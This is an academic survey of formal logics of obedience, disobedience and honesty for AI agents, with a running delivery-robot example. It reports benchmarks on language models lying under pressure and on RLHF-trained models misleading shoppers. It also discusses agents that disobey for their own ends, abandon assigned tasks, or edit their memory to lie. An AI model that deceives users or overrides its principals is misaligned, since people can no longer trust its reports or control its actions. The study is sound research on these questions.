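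The definition is as strict as the test for adoption, so a robot that has another sufficient reason to deliver, besides the command, doesn't count as obeying. A robot that can't deliver because the lift is broken hasn't obeyed either, though we wouldn't call it disobedient.

### Commands that pass through an intermediary

In Yamada's refined logic, a command changes only what its addressee owes to the person who gave it. If the manager tells a supervisor to get the parcel delivered, and the supervisor tells the robot, then the supervisor owes the delivery to the manager and the robot owes it to the supervisor. If the supervisor forgets to pass the order on, the robot has no obligation and can't be disobedient. If the manager cancels the delivery after the robot has been told, and the supervisor forgets to tell the robot about the cancellation, the robot still owes the supervisor a delivery.

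Norman and Reed ask who is responsible for what gets done. They have separate operators for actions and for states of affairs, but one is enough here. Let Resp(x, φ) mean that x is responsible for φ. Two principles matter:

- Resp(x, φ) → φ. An agent can be responsible only for what is actually the case.
- Resp(x, Resp(y, φ)) → Resp(x, φ). Whoever acts through another acts himself, as an old legal maxim has it.

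Under another rule, if y wholeheartedly satisfies x's command, then x is responsible for y's being responsible. For example, if the robot wholeheartedly makes a delivery as commanded, whoever gave the command is responsible for the robot's being responsible.

1. Resp(supervisor, Resp(robot, delivery)), because the robot has satisfied the supervisor's command.
2. Resp(robot, delivery), from 1.
3. Resp(supervisor, delivery), from 1 by the maxim.
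4. Resp(manager, Resp(supervisor, delivery)), because the supervisor has satisfied the manager's command by giving an order.
5. Resp(manager, delivery), from 4 by the maxim.

All three are responsible, so an agent who passes on a command is still responsible for it. But if the parcel never arrives, nobody is responsible for the delivery, since there wasn't one. We would need an account of what caused the failure to say who is to blame for it, and Norman and Reed deliberately leave that out.

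They also limit how far responsibility passes back up a chain of agents. In their example, a consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who goes home and murders his family. Their axioms make the consultant responsible for the possibility of the murders, which might amount to negligence. A stronger axiom would allow the conclusion that the consultant may become responsible for the murders themselves, but they advise against that axiom for most social systems.

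A manager who wants the supervisor to carry the parcel personally can add the condition that the supervisor not be responsible for anyone else delivering it. The condition doesn't single out one way of delegating, because people can delegate in many ways, including by hinting.

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, define delegation through the delegator's state of mind. When a company president orders an employee to represent the company at a press meeting, the president wants the employee to go and intends to communicate both this wish and the new obligation. The president must also have the power to oblige the employee, and the employee must not already have been obliged to go.

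A request that delegates a task can give permission to do it. For example, a mechanic may not touch your car until you ask him to repair it. Permitting something that was forbidden means adding an arrow, which Yamada's commands can't do. He argues that the soldier doesn't need a new permission, since firing at the captain's command was permitted all along. The same answer might work for the mechanic, but the logic would need a way to express "at the owner's request", which it lacks.

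### Four kinds of disobedience

Someone with authority may still give an immoral command. Yamada asks in a footnote whether such a command creates an obligation, and refers the reader to the conditions for issuing a command successfully. A manager's authority might not cover an order to lie, for instance. If it does, the robot has an obligation that it perhaps ought to breach.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm and divides it into four types.

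In *direct disobedience*, an agent disobeys for its own ends. For example, a house robot's owner, who has already had two beers, asks for another, but the robot goes off to charge because its battery is low. The owner may be too drunk to notice.

A *norm exception* has a justification. For example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way.

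*Civil disobedience* is meant to change the rule. For example, activists on a social media platform post pictures that it bans as explicit. They do this because the ban also covers breastfeeding and videos about checking for breast cancer.

*Trolling* is not supported by any argument. For example, a driverless car always breaks the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know that he can afford the fines.

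| | Direct disobedience | Norm exception | Civil disobedience | Trolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | no justification | justification | case for reform | none |
| Publicity | hides it | indifferent | wants it seen | wants it seen |
| Sanction | hopes to avoid it | expects none | accepts it | wants it |
| Response | sanction; audit the monitoring | record the breach; waive the sanction | sanction; consider changing the rule | sanction; ignore as a call for reform |

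Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a procedure for the institution that enforces the norms. The institution works out which norms applied and whether the agent breached any, then checks the agent's argument against the evidence. If there is a valid justification and the policy permits a waiver, the case is a norm exception. Otherwise the institution looks for a valid excuse, which would make the breach unintentional, then for signs of civil disobedience, then for signs of trolling. Any remaining breach counts as direct disobedience.

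This default treats honest mistakes harshly. Suppose the guide dog's sensor reports a car that isn't there. The evidence contradicts the justification the dog offers, so the case falls into the same category as the beer robot's unless the dog also offers the faulty sensor as an excuse.

The beer robot could also argue that a third beer would have been bad for its owner. That argument is relevant, and the evidence supports it, since the owner had already drunk two. An institution that accepted it would make the opposite error, waiving the sanction although the robot only wanted to charge. As with obedience, we can identify the agent's real reason only from what it would have done in other circumstances, for example with a full battery.

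Slavkovik and colleagues adapt Tucker's theory of reasons to model the agent's side of the decision. The theory gives each reason two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if the support for it at least equals the weight against it, and required if the weight against the alternative exceeds the support for the alternative.

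In their example, an agent on the platform compares open protest with obeying the ban. Protest has a weight of 8 for it and 3 against it, so it is acceptable. Obeying has a weight of 4 for it and 5 against it, so protest is also required. If the weight for obeying had been 5, either choice would have been acceptable. A single score for each option can't easily represent cases like this, where an agent *may* disobey but doesn't have to. The numbers are stipulated, and slightly different ones, representing a more timid agent, would have led it to obey.

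### Leaving the assigned task to help someone else

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares how five agent designs behave when an assigned task competes with other moral demands. In the simulation, a user sends a rescue vehicle to pick up a particular victim before a deadline. The vehicle may come across other victims on the way, and a norm forbids it from entering hazard zones.

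- The *amoral* agent pursues the assigned rescue and ignores everything else.
- The *utilitarian* agent turns aside for another victim whenever this raises a utility score, even if it has to cross a hazard zone.
- The *deontic* agent pursues only the assigned rescue but stays out of hazard zones.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent turns aside to raise the score but stays out of hazard zones.
- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but turns aside only if it can still complete the assigned rescue in time.

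In one scenario, the user assigns the vehicle to pick up John, but it could turn aside for Sheila. The utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents turn aside and miss John's deadline. The dutiful agent works out that it would lose John by turning aside, so it goes to him first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested every agent design on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims. In one condition, crossing a hazard zone took extra time. The deontic agent completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues in this condition and the amoral agent completed 72.6%, because going around the zone was often quicker. In the other condition, crossing broke the norm but took no extra time.

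| Agent | Assigned rescues completed when hazards cost no time |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% |

The dutiful agent also rescued more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic one, with an average of 1.54 compared to 1.36. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making, and the large gap between these two agents supports that conclusion.

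The experiment is less fair to utilitarianism. The score gives 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts 100 for each death. But the agent calculates it for the moment when it has just picked up the extra victim, when John may still be alive, so it doesn't count his death a few minutes later. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission would often make the same choice as the dutiful agent, without any special concern for commitments.

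The table also shows how often never breaking a norm prevents a rescue. When crossing a hazard zone took no extra time, the deontic and dutiful agents still failed to rescue the assigned victim on almost one map in five, while the amoral agent always succeeded. Those failures may be justified if the norm protects bystanders, but not if it protects the vehicle's paintwork. The dutiful agent can't distinguish these cases, because it rules out actions that break the norm before it considers utility.

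### Should designers build agents that can refuse?

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation, except in small controlled environments, and because the person giving a command may miss a danger, as when a guide dog's user can't see a car. Disobedience also shows the people in charge which of their rules work badly. Slavkovik and colleagues cite a stronger claim by Singh and Singh, that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to serve.

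Conflicting commands are another argument for designing robots that can refuse. In the São Paulo case, you disobey somebody whatever you do. A robot with two managers will sometimes be in the same position, and if its designer hasn't decided which orders it should refuse, something arbitrary, such as which order came last, will determine which one it disobeys.

The main argument against letting an agent refuse commands is that it may refuse because of poor judgement. A guide dog that overrides its user because of a faulty sensor may be more dangerous than one that obeys. In the rescue simulation, the agents most willing to leave their task lost the assigned victim most often. A user who sends a vehicle to John needs to know whether it will go. An agent that is able to refuse can also do so for bad reasons and present them as good, as the beer robot might.

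Slavkovik and colleagues rely on the institution to resolve this, but they assume it never makes mistakes and leave appeals to future work. They also leave out whistleblowing, which doesn't fit their table well because a whistleblower may have a good public reason and still need to stay anonymous.

The case for refusing a command depends largely on what the agent does instead. The guide dog refuses one step and continues to serve its user, whereas the utilitarian rescue vehicle replaces the user's plan with its own. The case is much stronger for the dog, since an unnecessary stop at a crossing usually delays the user by only a few seconds and the user can repeat the command. The rescue experiments don't test this kind of refusal, because the user never orders the vehicle to do anything wrong.

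A sensible design would let the parcel robot decline an order that would injure someone and require it to tell the manager at once that it has declined. The manager can then correct a mistaken refusal while there is still time to deliver the parcel.

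## How can a logic represent honesty?

Suppose the manager asks in the afternoon whether the parcel arrived by noon. If the robot miscounted the floors and took the parcel to the wrong one, its "yes" is honest but false. If it believes the parcel is still downstairs and says "yes" to avoid blame, its answer is dishonest, even if a clerk took the parcel up at eleven and the answer is true.

To separate these cases, let S φ mean that the robot tells the manager that φ, and let Bᵐ φ mean that the manager believes φ. B and I without a superscript still refer to the robot's beliefs and intentions.

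- **Truth:** S φ → φ. Whatever the robot says is so.
- **Sincerity:** S φ → B φ. The robot believes whatever it says.
- **No intent to deceive:** B ¬φ → ¬I Bᵐ φ. The robot doesn't intend the manager to believe anything that it takes to be false.

Honesty requires sincerity and no intent to deceive, for every φ, but it doesn't require truth. The condition on intent isn't limited to speech, so it also covers a robot that leaves an empty box on the fourth floor for the manager to find.

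For sincerity to be a reasonable demand, S φ has to mean that the robot *asserts* φ. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) describes a pupil, Robin, who is asked to read a sentence from her worksheet and comment on it. She reads out that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. Nothing is wrong with that, but it would be absurd for her to assert both halves herself, even though both could be true. G. E. Moore pointed out this absurdity in 1942. Likewise, a robot that reads a delivery label aloud doesn't assert what is written on it.

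### Lies, bullshit and half-truths

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, build a logic for belief, intention and communication. Belief obeys KD45, while intention and communication obey K, D and necessitation. Six more axioms connect the operators:

- I φ → B I φ and ¬I φ → B ¬I φ. The robot is never wrong about what it intends.
- S φ → B S φ and ¬S φ → B ¬S φ. It is never wrong about what it has told the manager.
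- S φ → I S φ and ¬S φ → I ¬S φ. Whatever it says or leaves unsaid, it does so on purpose.

Some of this is too strong. Communication here requires the hearer to receive the message, so a robot whose message gets lost can't wrongly believe that the manager received it. And a robot that has never thought of telling the manager the colour of the carpet counts as intending not to tell him.

The definitions of lying come from the philosopher James Mahon. The notion of bullshit comes from Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for statements made without caring whether they are true. The right-hand column applies each definition to the robot.

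| | Definition | The robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | S σ ∧ B σ | "No", having seen the parcel downstairs |
| Lie about truth | S σ ∧ B ¬σ ∧ I Bᵐ σ | "Yes", having seen it downstairs, and hoping the manager believes it |
| Lie about truthfulness | S σ ∧ B ¬σ ∧ I Bᵐ B σ | "Yes", hoping to pass for a robot that miscounted the floors |
| Bullshit | S σ ∧ ¬B σ ∧ ¬B ¬σ | "Yes", without having checked |
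| Withholding | ¬S σ ∧ B σ ∧ I ¬Bᵐ σ | It talks about its battery so that the manager won't find out |

A *half-truth* requires more conditions. The robot says "I set off with it at nine", which it believes and wants the manager to believe. It thinks this will lead him to conclude that the parcel arrived by noon (d). It believes ¬d but does not tell him so, and it intends him to believe d. It must also not think that he already believes d.

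The definition of a lie about truthfulness covers an example from Mahon. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells him that there are no informants in the organization. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, faults an earlier definition by O'Neill because the speaker's intention concerns only what the hearer thinks the speaker believes. But the crime boss does seem to be lying, which suggests that the criterion behind this objection is too narrow, and not only O'Neill's definition. Heidenreich prefers the lie about truth, which Sakama and colleagues had already published in 2010, because it is the only definition examined in the review that meets all the review's conditions.

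A robot that says "Yes, I flew it up" as a joke isn't lying under either definition, because it doesn't intend the manager to believe the statement.

### What follows from the definitions

Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever the robot says something and intends the manager to believe it, the robot is being sincere, lying or bullshitting. It is sincere if it believes what it says, lying if it believes the opposite, and bullshitting if it has no belief either way. Axiom D rules out believing both.

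Whenever the robot lies, it also withholds the truth. If it lies that d, it believes ¬d, and by D it hasn't said ¬d. Since the manager's beliefs are consistent, intending him to believe d implies intending him not to believe ¬d.

Moore's sentence can't be sincere. Suppose the robot sincerely says "the parcel arrived by noon, but I don't believe it did":

1. B(d ∧ ¬B d), by sincerity.
2. B d and B ¬B d, from 1.
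3. B B d, from B d by axiom 4.
4. ¬B B d, from B ¬B d by D.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

A conjunction is a lie if any part of it is a lie. If the robot truthfully says that it set off at nine and lies that the parcel arrived on time, the whole statement is a lie. Two pieces of bullshit can also add up to a lie. Suppose the robot had two parcels and knows there was time to deliver only one, but has forgotten which. Asked whether each arrived, it says yes both times, wanting the manager to believe both answers. Each answer is bullshit. But together the answers tell the manager that both parcels arrived, which the robot believes is false, so by the definitions they amount to a lie.

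The robot can't bullshit about its own beliefs, because axioms 4 and 5 ensure that it always believes either that it has a given belief or that it doesn't. It also can't lie without believing that it is lying. Both results depend on perfect introspection, which a designer can't assume.

A half-truth, on the other hand, is sincere. That is why honesty needs the condition about intent as well. Withholding is compatible with both conditions, since intending the manager not to learn ¬d is weaker than intending him to believe d. This seems right for a robot that keeps a colleague's secret. Sakama and colleagues mention a householder who doesn't tell a robber where the valuables are. They add, following the philosopher Thomas Carson, that withholding is wrong where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to inform, and that their logic can't express these. With an obligation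 operator we could write

O(S d ∨ S ¬d ∨ S(¬B d ∧ ¬B ¬d))

so that, once the manager has asked, the robot ought to say yes, no or "I don't know".

A logic with an obligation operator can also represent fraud, which Firozabadi and colleagues defined in the 1990s as breaching an obligation and deceiving somebody into thinking that one has met it. A robot commits fraud in this sense if it misses its deadline and persuades the manager that it met it.

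Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success. Sakama and colleagues write deception by lying as "the robot lies that σ, and as a consequence the manager believes σ". They describe deception in words as causing a *false* belief, but the formula doesn't require σ to be false. If the clerk has taken the parcel upstairs, the robot's lie gives the manager a true belief and still counts as deception under the formula.

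They also rank the forms of dishonesty. An agent shouldn't lie if bullshit would achieve its aim, shouldn't do either if withholding information would, and shouldn't do any of these if a half-truth would. The ranking fits what the speaker does, since only the half-truth is sincere, but the hearer may be no better off. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse people's purchases turned out after a language model misled them in a simulated shop. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Half-truths reduced buyers' benefit by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53 for claims without evidence. Before RLHF, the two had done about equal harm.

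### What the hearer concludes

Under rule R12 of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deontic cognitive event calculus, if one agent tells another that φ, the hearer believes that the speaker believes φ. So we may infer Bᵐ B d from S d.

This means that every lie about truthfulness succeeds. A lie about truth needs more than R12, which doesn't imply that the manager believes d. To believe d, he must also think that the robot is right about such things. Under Liau's definition of trust, which Sakama and colleagues report, the hearer believes both that the speaker believes what it says and that this belief is true.

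R12 has no exception for a hearer who already knows the truth. Suppose the manager watched the robot inspect the parcel on the ground floor at noon.

1. Bᵐ B ¬d, from what he saw.
2. Bᵐ B d, from the robot's "yes" by R12.
3. Bᵐ B(d ∧ ¬d), from 1 and 2, since the calculus closes beliefs under its own rules.

A contradiction implies everything, so the manager now believes that the robot believes everything. He ought to have concluded that it was lying.

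Honest speakers cause the same trouble, because beliefs in this calculus carry over to later times. If the robot says "yes" at two o'clock and "sorry, I miscounted, it didn't" at three, the manager still believes that the robot believes d, and now also believes that it believes ¬d.

The obvious repair is to make R12 a default. In *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a system that hears David say P normally concludes that David believes P and wants the system to believe P. If the system already believes that David believes the opposite, it draws only the second conclusion. It then believes that David said P, believes ¬P and wants to be believed, which is nearly the definition of a lie. The repair helps only a hearer who has prior evidence, so a robot can still fool a manager who lacks that evidence because he was in a meeting at noon. Handling corrections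 also requires a way for a later statement to replace the belief that an earlier one produced.

R12 mirrors the speaker's norm of sincerity. Zheng and colleagues used 12 language models to test whether an agent that follows the norm also expects it of others. The models generally rated Moore's sentences as more acceptable than contradictions and less acceptable than ordinary sentences. When Robin was reading aloud, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models with their reasoning mode on and 40 with it off, far more than for an ordinary sentence. When asked what they would say in a given situation, the models followed a belief norm and asserted what they believed even against their evidence. But as hearers, they attributed Moore's sentence to speakers in situations where they would not have said it themselves. Their written reasoning suggests that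 they were recalling the paradox and applying a known rule to the sentence, without working out what the speaker must believe.

### The order to lie

Suppose the robot's supervisor, who is responsible for the delay, orders it to tell the manager that the parcel arrived on time. The robot is also obliged to be sincere. Standard deontic logic represents the case as follows.

1. O S d, from the order.
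2. O(S d → B d), from the obligation to be sincere.
3. O S d → O B d, from 2 by K.
4. O B d, from 1 and 3.

The robot ought to believe that the parcel arrived by noon, although it saw the parcel on the ground floor.

The result is unsurprising in terms of ideal worlds, because in every ideal world the robot says d and is sincere, so it believes d. But it is perverse as guidance, because an obligation to be sincere should make the robot say what it believes, and here it requires the robot to change its beliefs to match its words. A robot that could edit its own memory would meet all its obligations by deleting what it saw at noon and then telling the lie without knowing it was one. The robot's beliefs should depend on its evidence, and the supervisor's order is not evidence about the parcel.

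One repair moves the belief out of the obligation, giving ¬B d → O ¬S d. If the robot doesn't believe d, it ought not to say d. The derivation is no longer valid, and the robot's belief and the order now together imply both O ¬S d and O S d. This better describes the problem as a conflict between honesty and the order, but axiom D makes the two obligations inconsistent. The designer has to rank them or decide that the supervisor has no authority to order a lie.

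A logic can keep both of the conflicting obligations if it labels each with the person it is owed to, as Yamada does for conflicting commands. If the robot owes the statement to its supervisor and sincerity to the manager, K can't combine the two obligations. Labelling doesn't help if the same person demands both.

The deontic cognitive event calculus blocks the conclusion through its grammar. The official syntax of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allows only an action, or refraining from one, as the content of an obligation. Believing isn't an action, so "the robot ought to believe d" isn't a formula. Neither is line 2, so a designer has to write sincerity with the belief as a condition, as in the first repair. (They don't keep to the restriction themselves. In their trolley example, what the agent ought to bring about is that two people don't die.)

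If we give up K for obligations, as Klein and Marra do for basic oughts, O B d no longer follows from lines 1 and 2. But their derived oughts still obey K, so "believe d" can return as a derived ought. This happens if the robot edits its memory in some possible future, because it can fulfil both basic oughts there and both become goals. Only a robot that can't change its beliefs at will has to choose between the order and sincerity.

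| Repair | Must the robot believe d? | What remains to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Belief as a condition | no | a conflict, which D makes inconsistent |
| Labels for the person owed | no, if two people make the demands | which of them to disappoint |
| Obligations only to act | no such formula | the same conflict |
| No K for basic oughts | yes, if it can edit its memory | otherwise, which ought ranks higher |

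It seems best to put the belief in the condition and rank sincerity above the order. This still permits the robot to edit its memory before speaking, so a designer needs a separate rule against tampering with evidence.

### Testing language models

Language models often face this conflict, because the company that deploys one can instruct it to mislead users. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models lie in such situations. It was designed to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that knows more will do better on most tests of truthfulness even if it is no more honest.

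Their 1,500 examples each contain a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral questions that reveal what the model believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. In one, the model's instructions give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. In another, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

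A model counts as having a belief only if it answers consistently when asked a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, its answers to two indirect questions must also be consistent. A second model identifies which answer each response commits the first model to, and a program compares the first model's response under pressure with its belief. The procedure agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

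Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2 percentage points.

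Ren and colleagues use nearly the same definition of lying as Sakama and colleagues, but they only compare what the model says with what it believes. Their scenarios are meant to supply the intention that somebody accept the statement, and they don't check whether the model has that intention. This matters most for the unfinished drafts, where a model may be closer to Robin reading her worksheet than to a witness giving evidence. They also deliberately exclude half-truths and omissions. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model that confidently asserts something on which it has no stable belief gets full credit for honesty, although Sakama and colleagues would call the assertion bullshit.

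Later work varies in which parts it tests.

| Test | How it establishes belief | Is intent tested? |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | consistent answers to neutral questions | no, the scenario supplies it |
| *Telling FIBS* | what the model must have learned in training, among other criteria | no |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | what the model says as an ordinary assistant | no |
| Bullshit Index | probability the model gives to an answer | no |

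*Telling FIBS* (2026) explicitly sets intent aside and looks for "knowing falsehoods", in which the model asserts at least one thing it believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks the model each question five times in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and counts an answer that contradicts those responses as a lie even when the model is playing a character. Under the logical definitions, a model playing a character is lying only if it intends the user to believe what the character says.

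The Bullshit Index of Liang and colleagues measures how weakly a model's claims are related to its beliefs, which MASK leaves out. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probability that the model privately gives to each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. A model that always says what it believes scores near 0, and so does one that always says the opposite. A score near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated.

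RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Before training for user satisfaction, the Llama-3-8b model in the simulated shop claimed that a product had the feature a buyer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information, and in 11.8% of cases where it knew the product lacked it. After training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's private probabilities had not deteriorated in the same way, so it mostly still had the right belief but had stopped reporting it.

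Those last cases show that the index and the logic define bullshit differently. Sakama and colleagues require that the speaker have no belief about the matter. A shop assistant that knows the feature is missing and says otherwise is therefore lying, if it intends the buyer to believe it. The index measures indifference to the truth over many statements. A robot that knows where every parcel is but answers by tossing a coin would score near 1, even though none of its answers is bullshit by the logical definitions. Frankfurt thought of bullshit as indifference to the truth, so the index is closer to his idea on this point.

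Some tests use "honesty" in yet another sense. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for Dutch government use, scores whether a model admits its limitations or confidently makes up a wrong answer. This is closest to a test for bullshit, but it may miss made-up answers that happen to be right.

### What counts as a model's belief

All of these tests except the Dutch one need a belief to compare with the statement. In the logic, KD45 guarantees that beliefs are consistent and that the agent is aware of them. For a language model, somebody has to check whether this is true. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. One answer to one question can't establish the last three.

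In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested coherence and use together. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They used some of the outputs to infer one number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other outputs. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse.

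This supports ascribing beliefs to capable models, at least about yes-or-no questions like these. It also supports asking them directly what they believe, since the probabilities they stated were fairly good measures of the inferred beliefs. The case is weaker for older and smaller models, where a mismatch between two answers may not reflect any belief. MASK's consistency checks are meant to screen out such cases.

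A model's stated reasoning is a poorer guide to what it believes. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives one model a normalized honesty score of 44.8%, or 56.8% when prompts made it reason about what it knew and which instructions conflicted. Yet in about 98% of tasks, the model's statement matched the conclusion of its reasoning. A model can decide in its reasoning to say something false, and its statement will then match that conclusion but not its belief.

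Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief shifts as it reasons. A belief elicited with a separate neutral question may therefore differ from the one the model had when it answered under pressure. Ren and colleagues checked for something like this by removing the pressure straight after GPT-4o answered and asking whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. In Sakama and colleagues' logic, a liar always believes that it is lying, so a model that answered this question sincerely would admit every lie.

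## Does fulfilling an obligation require acting knowingly and on purpose?

Lying requires a belief and an intention, but a robot can miss a deadline without either. It may leave the parcel downstairs on purpose, knowingly but with some other aim, or without noticing. In each case it ought to deliver the parcel and doesn't, so O d and ¬d are both true. To distinguish these cases, we need a logic of what an agent does. The best developed is stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988.

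### Seeing to it that the parcel arrives

Stit logic represents time as a tree. A *moment* is a point where the tree may branch, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. The agent's choice determines which group contains the actual history. Other agents and chance determine which history in that group is the actual one.

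Suppose the parcel is still on a shelf on the ground floor at half past eleven. The robot can carry it up the ramp or go and recharge. At the same moment, a clerk decides whether to walk past the shelf, and if he does, he will carry up any parcel he finds there.

| | Clerk walks past | Clerk stays at his desk |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the ramp | h1: parcel arrives | h2: parcel arrives |
| Robot recharges | h3: parcel arrives | h4: parcel doesn't arrive |

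The rows are the robot's choices, and the columns are the clerk's. The formula [a]φ, "agent a sees to it that φ", is true on a history if φ holds on every history in the group that a has chosen. On h2 the robot sees to it that the parcel arrives. On h3 the parcel also arrives, but the robot doesn't see to it, because its choice also allowed h4, where the parcel doesn't arrive. We needed this operator earlier to exclude the helpful clerk.

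On h1, the clerk also counts as seeing to it that the parcel arrives, because it arrives on both histories in his column. This is odd, since he found the shelf empty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), object that stit logic lacks counterfactuals and so has difficulty with some standard examples of causation. The clerk's case raises the same difficulty, because [a]φ expresses what a choice guarantees, not what caused the result.

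Without a further condition, an agent also counts as seeing to everything that was going to happen anyway. Many logicians therefore add the condition ¬□φ, where □φ means that φ holds on every history through the moment. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009) gives the example of a man thrown off a high building who lands on someone and kills him. The man had no choice but to fall, so with the extra condition he didn't see to the death.

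### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

"The parcel ought to arrive" doesn't specify who should bring it. John Horty, in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), argues that we can't turn it into an obligation to act just by inserting the agent, as in "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that the parcel arrives". Suppose each history has a numerical value, and "it ought to be that φ" means that φ holds on all the best histories. Suppose also that you can keep your five dollars or stake them on a chance of winning ten. On the best history you gamble and win, so it ought to be that you gamble. But it doesn't follow that you ought to gamble, because you might lose the five dollars.

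Horty therefore compares choices. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever else happens at that moment, and the reverse isn't true. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds on every history in every optimal choice. Gambling is better than keeping the money if you win and worse if you lose, so neither dominates the other. Both choices are therefore optimal, and you have no obligation to do either.

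For the robot, let a history be worth 1 if the parcel arrives by noon and 0 otherwise. Taking the ramp dominates recharging, so the robot ought to see to it that the parcel arrives. On h3 everything has turned out as well as it could, but the robot has still not done what it ought to do. And because h3 is one of the best histories, it is not true that it *ought to be* that the robot delivers. So neither kind of ought implies the other. (A manager's command matters in this theory only if the designer lets it affect the values.)

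### A hidden coin

Horty later found that his theory goes wrong when agents don't know what situation they are in. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) work through his puzzles in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. In one, somebody puts a coin on a table and covers it. You can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet pays €10, a wrong bet pays nothing, and not betting pays €5.

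If the coin is heads up, the only optimal choice is to bet on heads, and if it is tails up, the only optimal choice is to bet on tails. You ought to bet in either case, and you know that one of them holds, so you know that you ought to bet. But you don't know which bet to make, and a cautious person would take the €5 instead.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call Horty's ought *objective* and add a *subjective* one. To find it, we compare the agent's choices in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. The agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice results in φ in all these situations. Suppose a bet on heads pays €10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, a bet on tails pays the reverse, and not betting pays €5 either way. None of these choices dominates another, so you have no subjective obligation to bet. Horty's other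 two puzzles change only the payment for not betting.

| Payment for not betting | You objectively ought to | You subjectively ought to |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet correctly | (no obligation about betting) |
| €10 | end up with €10 | not bet |
| nothing | bet correctly | bet, on either side |

In the last row, you objectively ought to win, and you know this, but you can't *knowingly* win. You subjectively ought to do something only if you can knowingly do it. This is one version of the principle "ought implies can". *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) investigates ten versions.

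### Ten miners and two shafts

Ten miners are trapped together, either in shaft A or in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will fill halfway, and only the lowest miner will drown.

| Number saved | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
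|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Surely the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems the rescuers ought to block a shaft.

That argument is correct for the objective ought, as it was for the coin. The subjective ought doesn't help, because no row dominates another. The rescuers could never have a subjective obligation to block neither shaft, because they objectively ought to block one, and under an axiom in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023), nobody subjectively ought to do the opposite of what they objectively ought to do.

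The analysis also needs to include how likely each situation is. If p is the probability that the miners are in A, then blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p), and blocking neither saves 9. The rescuers should leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90% sure which shaft the miners are in.

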